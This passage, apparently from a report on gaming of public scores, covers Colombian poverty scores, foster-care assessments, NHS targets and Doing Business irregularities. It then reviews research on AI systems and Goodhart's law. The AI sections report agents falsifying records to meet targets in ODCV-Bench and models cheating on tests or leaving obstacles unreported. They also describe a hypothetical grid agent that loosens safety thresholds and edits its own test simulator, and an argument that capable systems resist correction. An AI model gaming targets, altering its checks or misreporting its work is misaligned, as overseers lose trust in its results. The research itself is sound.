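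## How officials, institutions and claimants have gamed public scores

Sensitivity tests take the data as given. But when money or jobs depend on a score, people have reasons to change the data, or to change what they do so that the data look better. Gaming means raising a score without advancing the goal it stands for. People have done this by changing the answers used to calculate a score, the work it measures or the laws it rates, and they have also done it from inside the office that publishes the score.

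### False answers in Colombia's poverty score

In the early 1990s Colombia's government began using a poverty score, Sisbén, to direct social spending. Municipal staff interviewed families at home, and a computer program turned the answers to about 24 questions into a score from 0 (poorest) to 100. Urban families scoring 47 or less qualified for subsidised health insurance and, after 2002, for a broad range of other programmes. *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Camacho and Conover, 2010) analysed about 18 million urban records from 1994 to 2003.

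The formula adds points for each answer. The table scores an invented family using the weights in Camacho and Conover's appendix. The family's main earner is self-employed and finished primary school. The family lives in a brick house with a cement floor, mains water and sewerage, and owns four basic appliances but no washing machine.

| Component | Most points possible | This family |
|---|---|---|
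| Education and social security | 30.59 | 6.44 |
| Housing and appliances | 24.44 | 18.28 |
| Household make-up and income | 27.61 | 5.65 |
| Utilities | 17.36 | 17.36 |
| Total | 100 | 47.73 |

The family narrowly fails to qualify. If it owned three appliances, it would score 46.80 and get the insurance. Anyone who knew the weights could see this, and there were stories of families hiding possessions and even borrowing and lending children.

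The central government had itself written the questionnaire and the program to try to protect the system, but municipalities processed the answers and decided when to interview. At first, local politicians exploited the timing. Many people believed that an interview alone brought benefits, and the number of interviews jumped around mayoral elections, most clearly in 1997. Camacho and Conover regard this as strategic but not necessarily corrupt.

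Some time after July 1997, the national planning agency explained the formula to municipal officials in a presentation and a pamphlet. In 1998 the distribution of scores began to show a sharp drop at the threshold of 47, with many families at or just below it and far fewer just above. The estimated drop had not exceeded 0.08 in the four years before, but it was 0.87 in 1998 and peaked at 1.68 in 2001.

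A sharp drop in the distribution of scores could have an innocent cause, and much of the paper tries to rule such causes out. The researchers used household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003 to calculate the same score for people who had nothing to gain from a low one, and those distributions were smooth. The scores produced by the formula's roughly 16 billion possible combinations of answers do not bunch at 47 either. Municipalities also had not turned to poorer neighbourhoods over time.

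The recorded totals mostly matched the recorded answers, so whoever lowered the scores had usually changed the answers from which the program calculated them. Camacho and Conover therefore searched for families with almost identical answers in the same municipality and month. They flagged about 415,000 people, of whom 97% fell below the threshold, compared with about half of the people in the 1993 survey. One municipality had supposedly interviewed some 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods on a single day. All of them scored 31, and their records named the same supervisor, coordinator and data-entry clerk, so it is very unlikely that neighbours had simply copied one another's answers.

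There is also a link to elections, but the evidence for it is weaker. In the six months before a mayoral election, the break at 47 was about 0.18 standard deviations larger in municipalities where the previous race had been one standard deviation closer. The link disappeared in other months, as one would expect if politicians were buying votes, but the estimate relies on only 132 observations. Municipalities with more community organisations or newspaper readers had smaller breaks, by less than a tenth of a standard deviation.

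Camacho and Conover roughly estimated that about three million people had altered scores, equal to a third of those who should have qualified. They put the cost at around 7% of the health and social security budget. All the altered scores they found had been lowered, so more people got insurance than the rules allowed. The manipulation may have done some good if those people were in real need, but a family that owed its score to a mayor was not necessarily among the neediest, and the money could have gone to people below the eligibility threshold. The published version of the study (2011) concludes that culture surely matters for corruption, but that the results also point to information and incentives. In 2003 the government introduced a new questionnaire and kept its formula secret.

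### Inflated needs in foster care

Staff at a child-welfare agency in Wisconsin altered scores largely to help the children in their care, whereas Colombian officials had votes to gain. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (Saxena and Guha, 2023) describes an assessment called Child and Adolescent Needs and Strengths (CANS), which rates a child on 104 items. It was meant to help the people around a child communicate and agree on a care plan. The state's system now also uses the answers to recommend mental health services, choose one of five levels of foster care, and calculate payments to foster parents. Caseworkers fill in CANS from what foster parents tell them, first within 30 days and then every six months.

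Everyone involved knows that higher recorded needs bring higher payments. Caseworkers told the researchers that the basic rate was too low and that good foster homes were scarce. Exaggerating a child's problems was a way to keep a foster family from giving up and the child from moving again. Some foster parents pushed for higher payments themselves. One supervisor described people who had received $1,500 for a previous child and then treated that as their standard rate. Experienced caseworkers taught new ones how to raise a score without attracting attention.

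Staff also changed scores for non-financial reasons. One child had a severe mental health crisis every holiday season, but the assessment covered only the past 30 days, so staff edited the scores in advance. When the system recommended a residential centre that had no places, they manipulated the answers to fit the home they could find.

Even if everyone reported honestly, foster parents would be paid less when their good care helped a child recover, because the child's score would fall. A supervisor complained that devoted foster parents could receive half the rate of people who put in no effort.

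This case came to light because a researcher sat in on 80 team meetings over two years and then interviewed 20 staff members, who talked openly about what they did. The study is good evidence of how and why people inflate such scores, but it covers only one agency and doesn't estimate how often they do so. It also suggests that any AI system trained on these records would treat the scores as measures of children's needs, although some reflect what it cost to keep a foster home open.

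### Hitting the target in English health care

From 2001 to 2005, the English National Health Service (NHS) rated its local organisations, called trusts, from zero to three stars. The rating was a composite of about 50 targets and indicators. A few key targets, mostly about waiting times, had the most influence. The health secretary called the first twelve zero-star hospitals the "dirty dozen", and six of their chief executives lost their jobs.

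Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, compare this regime to Soviet planning, which had produced three well-documented kinds of gaming:

- Ratchet effects occur when next year's target depends on this year's result, so managers hold back. A wise Soviet factory director exceeded the plan by 5%, never by 25%.
- Threshold effects occur when performance crowds around the target, because those already doing better can afford to let it slip.
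- Output distortions occur when people meet the target at the expense of things nobody measures.

They also classify the people involved. "Saints" report their own failures, and "honest triers" neither volunteer nor hide them. "Reactive gamers" share the government's goals but exploit the targets when they have a reason and an opportunity, while "rational maniacs" reject the goals and falsify data to conceal what they are doing. A ministry that sees only that a trust has met its target can't tell which kind it is dealing with. Honest managers may also start gaming the targets once they learn that honesty puts them at a disadvantage.

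Hospitals had a target that patients should spend no more than four hours in the emergency department. Some brought in extra staff and cancelled operations while the government was measuring. Others kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until they were confident of seeing them within four hours, which tied up ambulances that other people needed. A separate target gave hospitals 12 hours to find a bed for an emergency patient, and some responded by putting trolleys in hallways and counting them as beds.

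The worst documented harm came from a target for new appointments at an eye clinic. The hospital met it by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which no target covered, and 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result. Staff found the pattern through incident forms they filed for all patients, and Bevan and Hood think the true number is probably higher. This is the missing-attribute problem described earlier, except that people were doing the optimising instead of a machine.

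### Eight minutes

Ambulance trusts had to reach 75% of potentially life-threatening calls within eight minutes. Bevan and Hamblin (2009), in *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls*, explain how inspectors from the Commission for Health Improvement found that some trusts had falsified their times. In accurate records, the number of calls falls fairly smoothly as response times get longer. The inspectors fitted a trend to the calls recorded between seven and eight minutes, extended it by a minute, and compared it with the calls recorded between eight and nine. If many calls were missing, someone had probably changed their times to less than eight minutes. About a third of trusts had "corrected" times in this way.

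A spike at eight minutes can come from rounding rather than gaming. One trust had spikes at every whole minute because its recording system was so poor that staff entered many of the times by hand and rounded them.

Trusts could also change which calls counted. The share of emergency calls classified as life-threatening ranged from under 10% to over 50%, far more than real differences between places could explain. If a service reaches 60 of 100 such calls in time and then reclassifies 20 of the late ones as less serious, its result rises from 60% to 75% (60 of 80) with no change in response times. Many staff alleged that trusts did this, though the inspectors found hard evidence only once. Some trusts were also said to have moved ambulances from the countryside to towns, where they could reach more people within eight minutes. This involves no false data and does increase the number of quick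 responses, but it leaves rural patients worse off.

The practice continued after it was exposed. In 2006, after whistle-blowers contacted the NHS counter-fraud service, an audit found that six of 31 ambulance trusts had recorded response times inaccurately. Auditors later found that control room staff at the Wiltshire service had altered the times of nearly 600 of the most serious calls between April 2005 and July 2006. Inspectors had identified Wiltshire as one of the worst offenders up to three years earlier.

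### How much of the improvement was real

The English targets may still have improved response times despite this gaming. Three ambulance trusts met the eight-minute target in 2000–01, and 26 of 31 met it by 2004–05. The commission estimated that corrections to recorded times added at most 6 percentage points to any trust's result, while results had improved by up to 20. Falsified times therefore can't account for most of the largest gains. However, the estimate leaves out reclassified calls, and Bevan and Hamblin find the vague definitions more troubling than the altered times.

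A comparison within the United Kingdom is better evidence. After political devolution in the late 1990s, Wales and Scotland kept targets but did not publish rankings that shamed those who missed them. By March 2003, according to official figures, virtually nobody in England was waiting more than a year for a planned hospital admission, compared with 10% of waiting patients in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland. England as a whole met the ambulance target from 2003. Wales had the same target from the start, missed it, then lowered it to 65% and later to 60%, which its service also missed.

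Differences in definition don't explain the ambulance gap between England and Wales. Welsh auditors calculated that using English categories would have added only 0.6% to the number of life-threatening calls in Wales. Funding is harder to rule out. The Welsh service spent more per person than rural English services and did worse, but one international comparison attributes England's shorter hospital waits to large funding increases as well as targets. English managers also feared for both their jobs and their reputations, and comparing England with Wales cannot separate the effects of these fears.

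Patients also reported an improvement, though a smaller one than the official statistics suggested. In a 2004/05 survey, 77% of emergency patients said they had spent less than four hours in the department, up from 69% two years earlier but well below the official 96%. The journalist Nicholas Timmins, whom the LSE quotes in an account of Bevan's research, had no doubt that the regime worked and wrote that waits fell "sharply and steadily".

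It is much less clear whether patients were healthier as a result. The government had justified the ambulance target by saying it could save up to 1,800 lives a year. Bevan and Hamblin wanted the rating to include how many patients' hearts restarted after cardiac arrest, which would have been closer to that goal and would have exposed response times that improved only on paper. Setting a target also doesn't guarantee that services will meet it. Nuffield Trust's *Ambulance response times* records that England announced a redesigned set of ambulance targets in 2017 and that services have consistently missed them since early 2021.

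### Reforming for the ranking

*Doing Business*, an annual World Bank report, ranked up to 190 countries by how easy their regulations made it to run a firm. It measured things such as the time and cost of registering a company or getting an electricity connection, based mostly on what local lawyers and other specialists reported for a standard imaginary firm. Governments wanted to rise in the ranking, and the simplest honest way was to change the rules it measured.

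Russia openly made its rank in the World Bank's Doing Business report a target. In May 2012 President Vladimir Putin signed a decree ordering the government to raise the country from 120th place to 50th by 2015 and 20th by 2018. Russia ranked 51st in the edition published in 2015 and 28th in the last edition, for 2020. The World Bank changed its method during those years, so the ranks are not strictly comparable, but a climb of 92 places is too large to dismiss as noise.

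Russia's defenders can point to real changes, such as its rise from last of 183 countries for getting an electricity connection in the 2012 edition to seventh in the 2020 edition. Firms that get power sooner benefit whatever the government's motive. The ranking was also meant to prompt governments to respond, so a reform made to improve a country's rank is not in itself gaming.

It is unclear how far Russia's improvement extended beyond what *Doing Business* measured. The report assessed Russia through Moscow alone, and later through Moscow and St Petersburg, so a reform in those two cities counted as a national reform. It also looked at regulations more than at how officials treated firms. On Transparency International's index of perceived corruption, Russia scored 28 out of 100 in both 2012 and 2019. That index is a rough measure of something different, but it gives no sign that dealing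 with the Russian state had become generally easier.

Gaming that changes only the measured rule involves no forged data, so detecting it requires comparing the rule with experience that the score leaves out. In 2015 the economists Mary Hallward-Driemeier and Lant Pritchett made this comparison for developing countries, using the World Bank's own surveys of firms. They found that the legally required times in *Doing Business* were a poor guide to how long firms said the same procedures had taken them. A government could therefore climb the ranking by changing the law while the typical firm's experience stayed much the same. Russia's rise looks like a mixture of real improvement and changes on paper, and the ranking alone cannot show the proportions.

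### Changing the score from inside

The people who produce a score can also manipulate it. According to the World Bank (2021), staff reported irregularities in the 2018 and 2020 editions of *Doing Business* internally in June 2020. Management paused the report, ordered reviews and audits, and ended the series in September 2021. On the same day, as the World Bank's *Statement on Release of Investigation into Data Irregularities in Doing Business* (2021) announced, its board released an outside inquiry by the law firm WilmerHale. Machen, Jones and colleagues (2021), in *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020*, set out to establish how improper changes to four countries' data had come about. The World Bank had already published corrected ranks in December 2020:

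| Country and edition | Published rank | Corrected rank |
|---|---|---|
| China, 2018 | 78 | 85 |
| Saudi Arabia, 2020 | 62 | 63 |
| United Arab Emirates, 2020 | 16 | 16 |
| Azerbaijan, 2020 | 34 | 28 |

The changes had flattered China and, slightly, Saudi Arabia. They made no difference to the Emirates' rank and cost Azerbaijan six places.

In China's case, attempts to change the method came before changes to the data. A press summary quoted in *World Bank Staff Boosted China and Saudi Arabia Rankings* describes failed efforts in the days before publication to lift the country from 85th place, for example by adding Hong Kong's data to its score. The investigators reported that Kristalina Georgieva, then the World Bank's chief executive, "became directly involved", and that staff altered China's data on starting a business, legal rights in borrowing, and paying taxes.

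Outsiders could have caught the inclusion of Hong Kong in China's score more easily than the changed answers about Chinese credit law. Anyone reading the report could have seen that Hong Kong was now included and asked why, whereas a changed answer looks like any other. Devex's *The World Bank's Doing Business scandal* reports the investigators' account that Georgieva approved changes that "could be justified in light of differing expert opinions". The builder of an index has the same freedom when choosing between defensible goalposts or weights, but here people chose among defensible answers with the desired rank in mind. The published rank of 78 was also China's rank the year before, so readers would have seen no change.

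Georgieva, who had become head of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) by the time of the inquiry, told Devex that she disagreed "fundamentally with the findings and interpretations" about her role. The IMF (2021) announced on 11 October that its board had met again with her and WilmerHale's representatives. Later that day the board decided that the evidence did not conclusively demonstrate that she had played an improper role and reaffirmed its confidence in her. In 2024 it gave her a second term. The board's 2021 decision concerned her conduct and did not reinstate the published data, which the World Bank had already corrected.

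The internal reports came more than two and a half years after the 2018 edition was published. The investigators described a "toxic culture" and "fear of retaliation" among staff working on the later edition, which helps explain why people might have kept quiet. The World Bank has since launched a successor called B-READY.

### What the cases share and what they miss

| Case | What was at stake | Cut-off | Who supplied the data | How it came to light |
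|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sisbén | Health insurance and votes | Score of 47 | Families and municipal staff | Break in the distribution, repeated answers |
| Foster care | Payments and stable homes | Levels of care | Foster parents and caseworkers | Two years of observation and interviews |
| English ambulances | Managers' jobs and reputations | 8 minutes, 75% of calls | The rated services | Inspections, spikes in the data, whistle-blowers |
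| *Doing Business* | National prestige | None, only ranks | Outside specialists and World Bank staff | Internal reports |

In every case, someone with a stake in the result helped produce the data, or worked for an organisation that did. People also knew enough about the formula to see which changes would help. Sisbén offers the best evidence that this knowledge matters, because the cliff appeared within months of officials learning the weights, although the public was also learning that an interview alone was not enough. Foster care staff learned without a pamphlet, by seeing the payment that each set of answers produced.

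Sharp thresholds probably cause less gaming than the record suggests, because they make gaming easier to detect as well as more tempting. A tiny change can bring a large reward, but it can also leave a visible pattern. If an ambulance clerk changes every late response to 7 minutes 59 seconds, the times form a spike. The 2006 audit found that some services started the clock late. If a service did so by half a minute on every call, all its times would shorten equally. The distribution would stay smooth, with no calls missing just above eight minutes, and the inspectors' test would very likely not detect the gaming. Foster care payments have no single sharp cut-off, and nobody found the inflation there by looking at a graph.

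Bevan and Hood describe the evidence of gaming in the NHS as largely haphazard, because nobody audited the data systematically. They add that a government that wants to announce shorter waits has little reason to search for false figures. The studies they cite found gaming in 7% to 33% of the trusts examined, but these covered different targets and used different methods, so the range is a poor guide to how common gaming was overall. The Colombian study could detect gaming only because researchers could examine millions of individual records, which few agencies release.

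Irregularities in the data can also be honest mistakes. The ambulance service whose records showed a spike at every minute was careless, not dishonest. Many of the Colombian scores that did not match the recorded answers used the wrong minimum wage, which staff may have entered by accident. An agency that treats every irregularity as gaming will therefore accuse honest people, though it will miss careful cheats if it counts only proven fraud. Most known cases involve crude methods, sharp cut-offs or a colleague who disclosed the gaming, so a clean audit is weak evidence that nobody is gaming a score more discreetly.

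## What AI systems do when they are told to raise a score

Officials in Colombia and England gamed scores because votes or jobs depended on them. An AI system has no such stake, but a score can still fail when the system tries to raise it, often without any cheating. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts these failures into four variants.

### Four variants of Goodhart's law

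Regressional failure happens because scores contain error, so picking the highest-scoring option also tends to pick error that raised its score. For example, an agency tests 100 versions of a letter to claimants and keeps the one with the best satisfaction rating. Part of that rating was luck, so the letter gets a lower rating the following year.

In the extremal variant, a score moves outside the range in which anyone has observed how it relates to the goal. In a benefits office where phone calls last 8 to 20 minutes, shorter calls may go with clearer advice. But if a system cuts calls to two minutes, it does so by having advisers hang up on people. Either the analyst fitted too simple a relationship, or the relationship itself changes beyond some point. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads low in winds stronger than it was built for.

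The causal variant arises when someone changes the score without advancing the goal. Well-run offices may get few complaints, but a system can also reduce complaints by making the form harder to find, which leaves the service unchanged. In a subtler case, a teacher trains pupils in test-taking. Their results on two tests rise, but each result now predicts the other less well, so selecting pupils by either one works worse than before.

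In the adversarial variant, somebody with different goals exploits the measure. If a system sends inspectors to contractors who file late reports, contractors can avoid inspection by filing on time and filling gaps in the reports with guesses. Most of the human gaming described earlier is adversarial. Manheim and Garrabrant also put "cobra effects" in this category, named after a supposed bounty on cobras in colonial India that led people to breed them.

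An AI system can produce the first three kinds of failure while doing exactly what its designers asked. It becomes an adversary only when it works around their intentions, and evidence of that appears later in this section.

### How much of a high score is noise

The regressional variant is simple enough to calculate. Suppose a plan's score is its true value plus an independent error, and both follow normal distributions centred on zero. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, show that the expected true value of a plan with score m is then

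m × V(value) / (V(value) + V(error)),

where V is the variance. With equal variances this is m/2, so half of any high score is expected to be noise. Symmetry gives the same answer, because nothing distinguishes the value from the error. Equal variance alone isn't enough if the two distributions have different shapes.

The table shows what happens when a system picks the best-scoring plan from a larger and larger set, with both variances equal to 1.

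| Plans considered | Expected score of the winner | Expected true value | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 2.72 |

Searching harder increases the true value, but also how far it falls short of the score. An agency that faces only this kind of error will be disappointed by its results, but searching harder will not make them worse.

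*Embedded Agency* (2019) says this variant seems the easiest to beat. The analyst uses Bayesian statistics to shrink each score toward the average, shrinking scores more when they are expected to be noisier. This can change the decision when some scores are noisier than others. Suppose true values have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A small office scores 2.0 with an error variance of 3, and a large one scores 1.2 with an error variance of 0.5. After shrinking, the small office has an expected value of 0.5 and the large one 0.8, so the large office is the better choice.

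Combining indicators can also help. If four indicators reflect the same quality and their errors are independent, averaging them cuts the error variance to a quarter, and noise makes up a fifth of a high score instead of half. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) suggests aggregating several proxies in this way but leaves it to future work. The benefit would largely disappear if the indicators drew on the same faulty records.

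### When harder optimisation does damage

Some errors distort a score far more than others. Suppose every claim in an office takes 30 days, but 5% are recorded as taking −335 days because a clerk mistyped the year. The average recorded wait falls to under 12 days. An agency searching for its fastest office may then select the one that makes this mistake most often.

A heavy-tailed distribution produces extreme values much more often than a normal distribution does. If errors have heavier tails than true values, an extreme score is more likely to come from an extreme error than from extreme quality. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study how this affects selection and distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, under which further optimisation is useless, from a strong one, under which it is harmful.

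They also estimate how selective one can be before the score stops being a useful guide among the selected options. The table applies their two rules of thumb, where r is the correlation between score and goal among all options. The limit is roughly √(1/r² − 1) with thick-tailed errors and roughly exp(−1/(2(1/r² − 1))) with normal errors.

| Correlation of score and goal | Limit with thick-tailed errors | Limit with normal errors |
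|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | top 48% | top 12% |
| 0.99 | top 14% | top one in 50 billion |

An agency would need a correlation of 0.99995 between its indicator and its actual goal to select the top 1% safely under thick-tailed errors, and no public indicator is likely to have one that high. A high correlation in past data is therefore poor reassurance unless someone has looked at the largest errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang add that tests on a fixed set of data miss changes that the system causes once it is running.

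The models above mostly assume that the error is independent of the goal, but Majka and El-Mhamdi drop that assumption. When both are normally distributed and the goal varies more than the error, the goal keeps rising even as its correlation with the score fades, a case they call benign. In a second example, large errors tend to occur where the goal is poorly met, and pushing the score up drives the goal to its minimum. This could plausibly happen in public services, since a badly run office may also have the least reliable records.

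Developers often try to contain such errors by penalising a system for moving away from its original behaviour. This is usually measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares how likely the old and new systems are to take each action. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this penalty can fail completely when errors are heavy-tailed. For example, a system could behave normally 99.9% of the time and exploit an error worth 10,000 points in the remaining 0.1%. Its average score would rise by 10 and its KL divergence would stay small, but nobody would be better served. The penalty works as intended when errors are light-tailed and independent.

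Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models, which are trained to score a language model's answers, and found that the scores looked light-tailed. This is moderately good news, although they think the errors in the scores are probably not independent of the answers' quality.

They also note that a bounded reward prevents the catastrophic outcome. Many composite indicators already have bounds because of their goalposts, but the bound has to apply to each case. Bounding the office's average would do nothing about the mistyped years. Counting every impossible wait as zero would bring the average back to 28.5 days. A bounded score can still reward a false result, but it stops a handful of them from outweighing everything else.

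### Proxies in simulated policy problems

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) tested what happens when AI systems are trained on reasonable-looking proxies in simulators, three of which resemble public policy or health care. In the traffic simulator, a few automated cars influence the flow of human drivers. The true goal is short journeys, and the proxy is average speed. Higher average speed usually means shorter journeys in ordinary traffic, but a system trained on speed alone learned to block the on-ramps. Cars on the motorway then moved freely, while those behind the block never arrived.

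In the pandemic simulator, the system sets lockdown rules, and the proxy leaves out the political damage some decisions cause. In the third simulator, the system gives insulin to simulated diabetes patients under a proxy that prioritizes saving money on insulin. The table shows the true reward in each simulator, in units that differ between rows. Numbers closer to zero are better.

| Simulator | Ordinary policy | Trained on the proxy alone | Trained on the proxy, kept near the ordinary policy | Trained on the true goal |
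|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.4 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.3 | −29.6 | −10.2 | −2.65 |
| Blood glucose | −72.6 | −599 | −47.6 | −43.4 |

Every proxy was correlated with the true goal under the ordinary policy, but optimising it without limits led to much worse results than keeping that policy. Keeping the optimised policy close to the ordinary one achieved most of the possible gain in two simulators but only about a fifth in the pandemic simulator.

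It matters how one measures closeness. A glucose controller that gives slightly less insulin each time looks almost normal action by action, yet its patients end up far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore compare the situations that the two policies lead to, and prove that

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × D)) / r,

where r is the correlation under the ordinary policy, D is a measure of distance between those situations (the chi-squared divergence), and gains are in standard deviations. With r = 0.8, a proxy gain of 1 and D = 1, the true gain is at least 0.5. If the system had to move as far as D = 4 for the same proxy gain, the bound would be negative and guarantee nothing.

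The table somewhat overstates how well the methods would work in practice, because the researchers report each method's results at the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward. An agency that relies on a proxy probably cannot observe the true reward, so it would have difficulty choosing the penalty strength this way.

### Over-optimisation in language models

The experiments by Gao and colleagues gave this subject its first careful measurements. Human judgements are expensive, so a large reward model played the part of the humans. Smaller reward models learned from its verdicts and served as proxies. The researchers then pushed a language model towards high proxy scores, either by reinforcement learning or by generating many answers and keeping the best one. With the second method, the "gold" score from the large model followed

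R = d(α − βd),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, and α and β depend on the proxy. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back where it started at twice that distance, while the proxy score keeps climbing. Since regressional error alone could not make the gold score fall, Gao and colleagues mainly blame the extremal variant. Larger proxies trained on more data held up better. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons to learn from, the proxies were hardly better than chance.

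These were GPT-3-era models, but the pattern has persisted. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar rise and fall in methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. Correcting for one known exploit, a preference for long answers, did not eliminate the pattern.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how far one should push for a given amount of preference data. They find that the achievable gain grows roughly as

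√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. Pushing K well beyond log M gains nothing and risks over-optimisation. The formula fitted their experiments closely, with a 70-billion-parameter model in the role of the humans and up to 300,000 comparisons. It is a sobering result for anyone who hopes to buy safety with more surveys: going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the achievable gain by only about 41%. Whether it carries over to a benefits agency's score is unknown, but the general lesson probably does, that what an agency knows about people's preferences limits how hard it should optimise.

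### Whether to limit the optimiser

Some researchers conclude that designers should restrict optimisation itself. Marklund and colleagues, whose theorem on fixed outcome objectives was discussed earlier, describe a hypothetical agent that runs software for an electricity grid and earns reward for fewer outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them. It also alters the simulator that tests its code. Designers could rule out either move once they had thought of it, but there are too many possible moves to list. Marklund and colleagues prove that a suitably limited agent does better, a result they call "Goldilocks' Law", but the proof does not show how to find a suitable limit. The catastrophe theorem also depends on a strong assumption, that knowing the value of one outcome (or one cluster of similar outcomes) reveals nothing about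 the others.

Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that developers never specify exactly what they mean, and that training never delivers exactly the objective they specified. Nobody can measure the tails of the resulting error, or therefore predict where optimisation becomes harmful. They also expect very capable general-purpose systems to tend to resist correction, because being corrected lowers their score. They therefore want to limit optimisation as a matter of principle, either by stopping training early with a safety margin or by restricting the size of the model.

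The paper's literature review cites philosophers who dispute that capable systems will inevitably seek to preserve themselves. The step from unknown tails to harmful ones is also weaker than it looks, because not knowing the error doesn't make the worst case likely. The argument still has force as a rule for irreversible decisions, but much less for a program that plans staff rotas, where the agency can check the real results every month and go back to the old rota.

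*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) considers two kinds of restrained agent. A satisficer takes the first action above some threshold, while a quantilizer picks at random from, say, the top 10% of actions. According to the paper, both weaken the system's planning in general and are unlikely to be worth the loss in performance.

A small example shows what an agency would gain in return. Of 1,000 possible plans, five exploit a flaw in the score and therefore score highest. An ordinary maximiser always picks one of these five. A quantilizer that draws from the top 1% picks one of them half the time, and one that draws from the top 10% does so 5% of the time. The 5% rate is a large improvement for a yearly decision, but a system that decides daily would still pick one of the five about 18 times a year.

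The objection that settling for a good-enough score sacrifices performance seems weaker in public services than in the commercial race to build capable models. An agency often wants decisions within ten days and has no particular use for getting them in nine. *Resolving Multi-Goal Trade-Offs in Single-Pass Decision Models* (2026) revives Herbert Simon's 1955 proposal to set an aspiration level for every criterion and accept an option that meets them all. But the levels must be modest. Kwa and colleagues show that when errors in the score are heavy-tailed, an agent that accepts anything above a very high threshold does no better on the real goal than one choosing at random.

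### Agents with performance targets

The research so far concerns systems that train against a score, but many agencies are more likely to take a finished language model, give it tools and tell it what target to meet. The benchmark ODCV-Bench, whose latest version covers 12 models, examines this situation. Each of its 40 scenarios gives an agent a multi-step task and a key performance indicator in a simulated workplace. In the mandated version the instructions require the result, while in the incentivised version they only make clear that success depends on it. The instructions never call for anything improper, but the agent can usually find an improper way to reach the target, such as falsifying records.

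Four AI models judge each run on a scale from 0 to 5, and a median of 3 or more counts as a violation. The rates ran from 0% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8% for Grok 4.20, and nine of the 12 models were at 25% or above. Since every model faced both versions of each scenario, one can see how much the wording mattered:

| Result across the two versions | Number of pairs |
|---|---|
| No violation in either | 284 |
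| Violation in both | 109 |
| Violation only when the result was mandated | 50 |
| Violation only when it was incentivised | 30 |

Agents broke the rules in 34% of the mandated runs and 29% of the incentivised ones. An agency therefore can't protect itself just by avoiding commands, because agents break the rules nearly as often when they are told that performance counts.

When the researchers later showed models their own violating runs, the models judged between 61% and 96% of them unethical, so ignorance of the rules does not explain the violations either. The setting affected how often models broke the rules, in ways that are hard to predict. Two scenarios involved almost the same check of experimental data, but models manipulated the data in 66.7% of runs when preparing a journal article and 4.5% when preparing a grant renewal.

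Newer models were not reliably better. Across nine product families, the violation rate rose in four and fell in five compared with the previous generation. Only two changes were clearly larger than sampling noise, and both were increases, from 6.3% to 21.2% for GPT and from 40.0% to 62.8% for Grok. In three families, the newer models' violations were less severe on average.

ODCV-Bench is a stress test, so its rates don't directly measure how often deployed agents misbehave. The scenarios are synthetic, and all the agents used the same simple software framework. No human checked the AI judges' scores, although each pair of judges agreed on what counted as a violation in at least 86% of cases. Newer models have since replaced most of the leading models tested.

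Models have also exploited loopholes in other tests meant to measure them, according to reports that NIST, the United States' standards agency, reviewed in late 2025. In one study that NIST cites, researchers made versions of common tests that models could pass only by cheating. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more.

### The newest models

OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its new models took fewer improper actions in workplace tests but left more obstacles unreported. These omissions may be the bigger problem for a public agency. An official who reads that an agent has processed a claim will assume it saw the claimant's payslips. If the agent could not open them and didn't report this, the decision may be wrong without any record of a broken rule.

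As of early December 2026, there appears to be no documented case of an AI agent gaming a performance score inside a government agency. This is weak reassurance, because few agencies are known to have given an agent such a score, and gaming by humans often took years to be exposed even when many people knew about it.

### How AI gaming differs from human gaming

Some English hospital managers and some agents in ODCV-Bench falsified records when they had a target they could not easily meet honestly. Unlike a manager, an agent has no career to protect, so a public agency can't remove its motive by lowering the stakes for it. The pressure on an agent comes from its training and from the wording of the task.

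AI systems can exploit flaws in a scoring rule faster than people can, and on a larger scale. Colombian officials needed a briefing on their formula, but an agent with access to the records and the scoring rule can find a flaw within a single task. If every office uses the same model, an update may introduce the same bad behaviour in all of them on the same day.

That uniformity helps investigators because identical agents are likely to leave identical traces. An agency can also log everything an agent does and rerun it on the same case with a different target, which nobody can do with a hospital manager. But human gaming was often discovered because a colleague objected, and a team of copies of one model may include no agent that would object.

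The most important difference between AI systems and human staff is whether developers can train a model to respect the intent of a target, and the evidence that they can is encouraging but thin. Claude Opus 4.7 committed no violations in 80 runs, half of which mandated the result, and no comparable record exists for a human workforce under such pressure. The models' judgements of their own runs suggest that they often recognise what the people who set the target would object to, so training has to make them act on it. But the GPT family got worse from one version to the next, and good behaviour in 40 known scenarios may not extend to an unfamiliar office. An agency that updates its model should therefore treat the new version as unproven in its own work, even if it has performed well elsewhere.

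## Building and running a score that is harder to game

An agency can reduce the benefit of gaming a score and detect gaming sooner, but it can't prevent gaming entirely, and every method has drawbacks. Most of the evidence comes from scores that people tried to influence, so applying it to an AI system usually requires inference.

### Weighting indicators by how easily they move

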